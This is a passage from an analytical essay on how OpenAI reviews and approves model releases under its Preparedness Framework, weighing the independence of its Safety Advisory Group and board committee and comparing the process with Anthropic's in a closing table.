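At OpenAI, most of the safety review happens before the directors hear about a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets out the steps. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities and write up the results, along with the evidence that the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews both and recommends what to do. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk. The directors can ask for information, review the decision and reverse it.

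OpenAI's leaders appoint the advisory group, so its members depend on the people they advise. The framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The public announcement is a good requirement because it warns outsiders that the company is relying on marginal risk.

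In July 2026 OpenAI put research and safety under one executive. There is a reasonable case for this. Working closely with the business can give safety staff influence, as it did for some of the risk officers Mikes studied, and safety researchers can do more if they are involved while a model is still in training. A single executive can also move staff and computing power to safety work without a long argument between departments.

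But it is also dual-hatting one level below the chief executive, because someone who has to deliver better models now also manages the people most likely to report that a model is not ready. Leike complained in 2024 that safety had lost out to products even when it had its own leaders. Under the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, this executive could not also be the one who monitors risk.

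OpenAI also reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, though this is disputed. The dispute may partly be over what counts as disbanding, since a company can break up a team and keep both the people and the work. For the committee, it matters more whether anyone outside research still runs the tests for catastrophic abilities and can take a bad result straight to Kolter. If every result passes through the executive who wants to launch the model, the directors could have an absolute veto and never learn that they should use it, a problem much like the 2023 board's.

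OpenAI's committee therefore has more power than Anthropic's trustees, and its chair, Kolter, understands the technology better than most of the trustees do. Its members' motives also look fairly sound because Altman does not employ them, though most of them share responsibility for the business. Its weakness is that part-time directors depend on reports from a company that has just moved its safety staff closer to research. The committee could easily become more credible to outsiders by publishing each year how many releases it had reviewed, delayed or changed.

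The table shows how a release proceeds at each company, based on Anthropic's July 2026 policy and OpenAI's April 2025 framework and October 2025 restructuring.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the risk assessment | Internal experts | Internal staff, with review by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who approves the release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or someone he designates |
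| Who hears about it | Board, trust and at least 200 employees | Safety and Security Committee |
| Who else can block it | Board; also the trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Safety and Security Committee or the board |
| Who can remove those blockers | The trust removes most directors; founders and employees together can overrule the trust | The Foundation's board, which includes Altman, chooses the committee |
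| When outsiders must review it | When a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, or the trust asks | No comparable trigger in the committee's powers |
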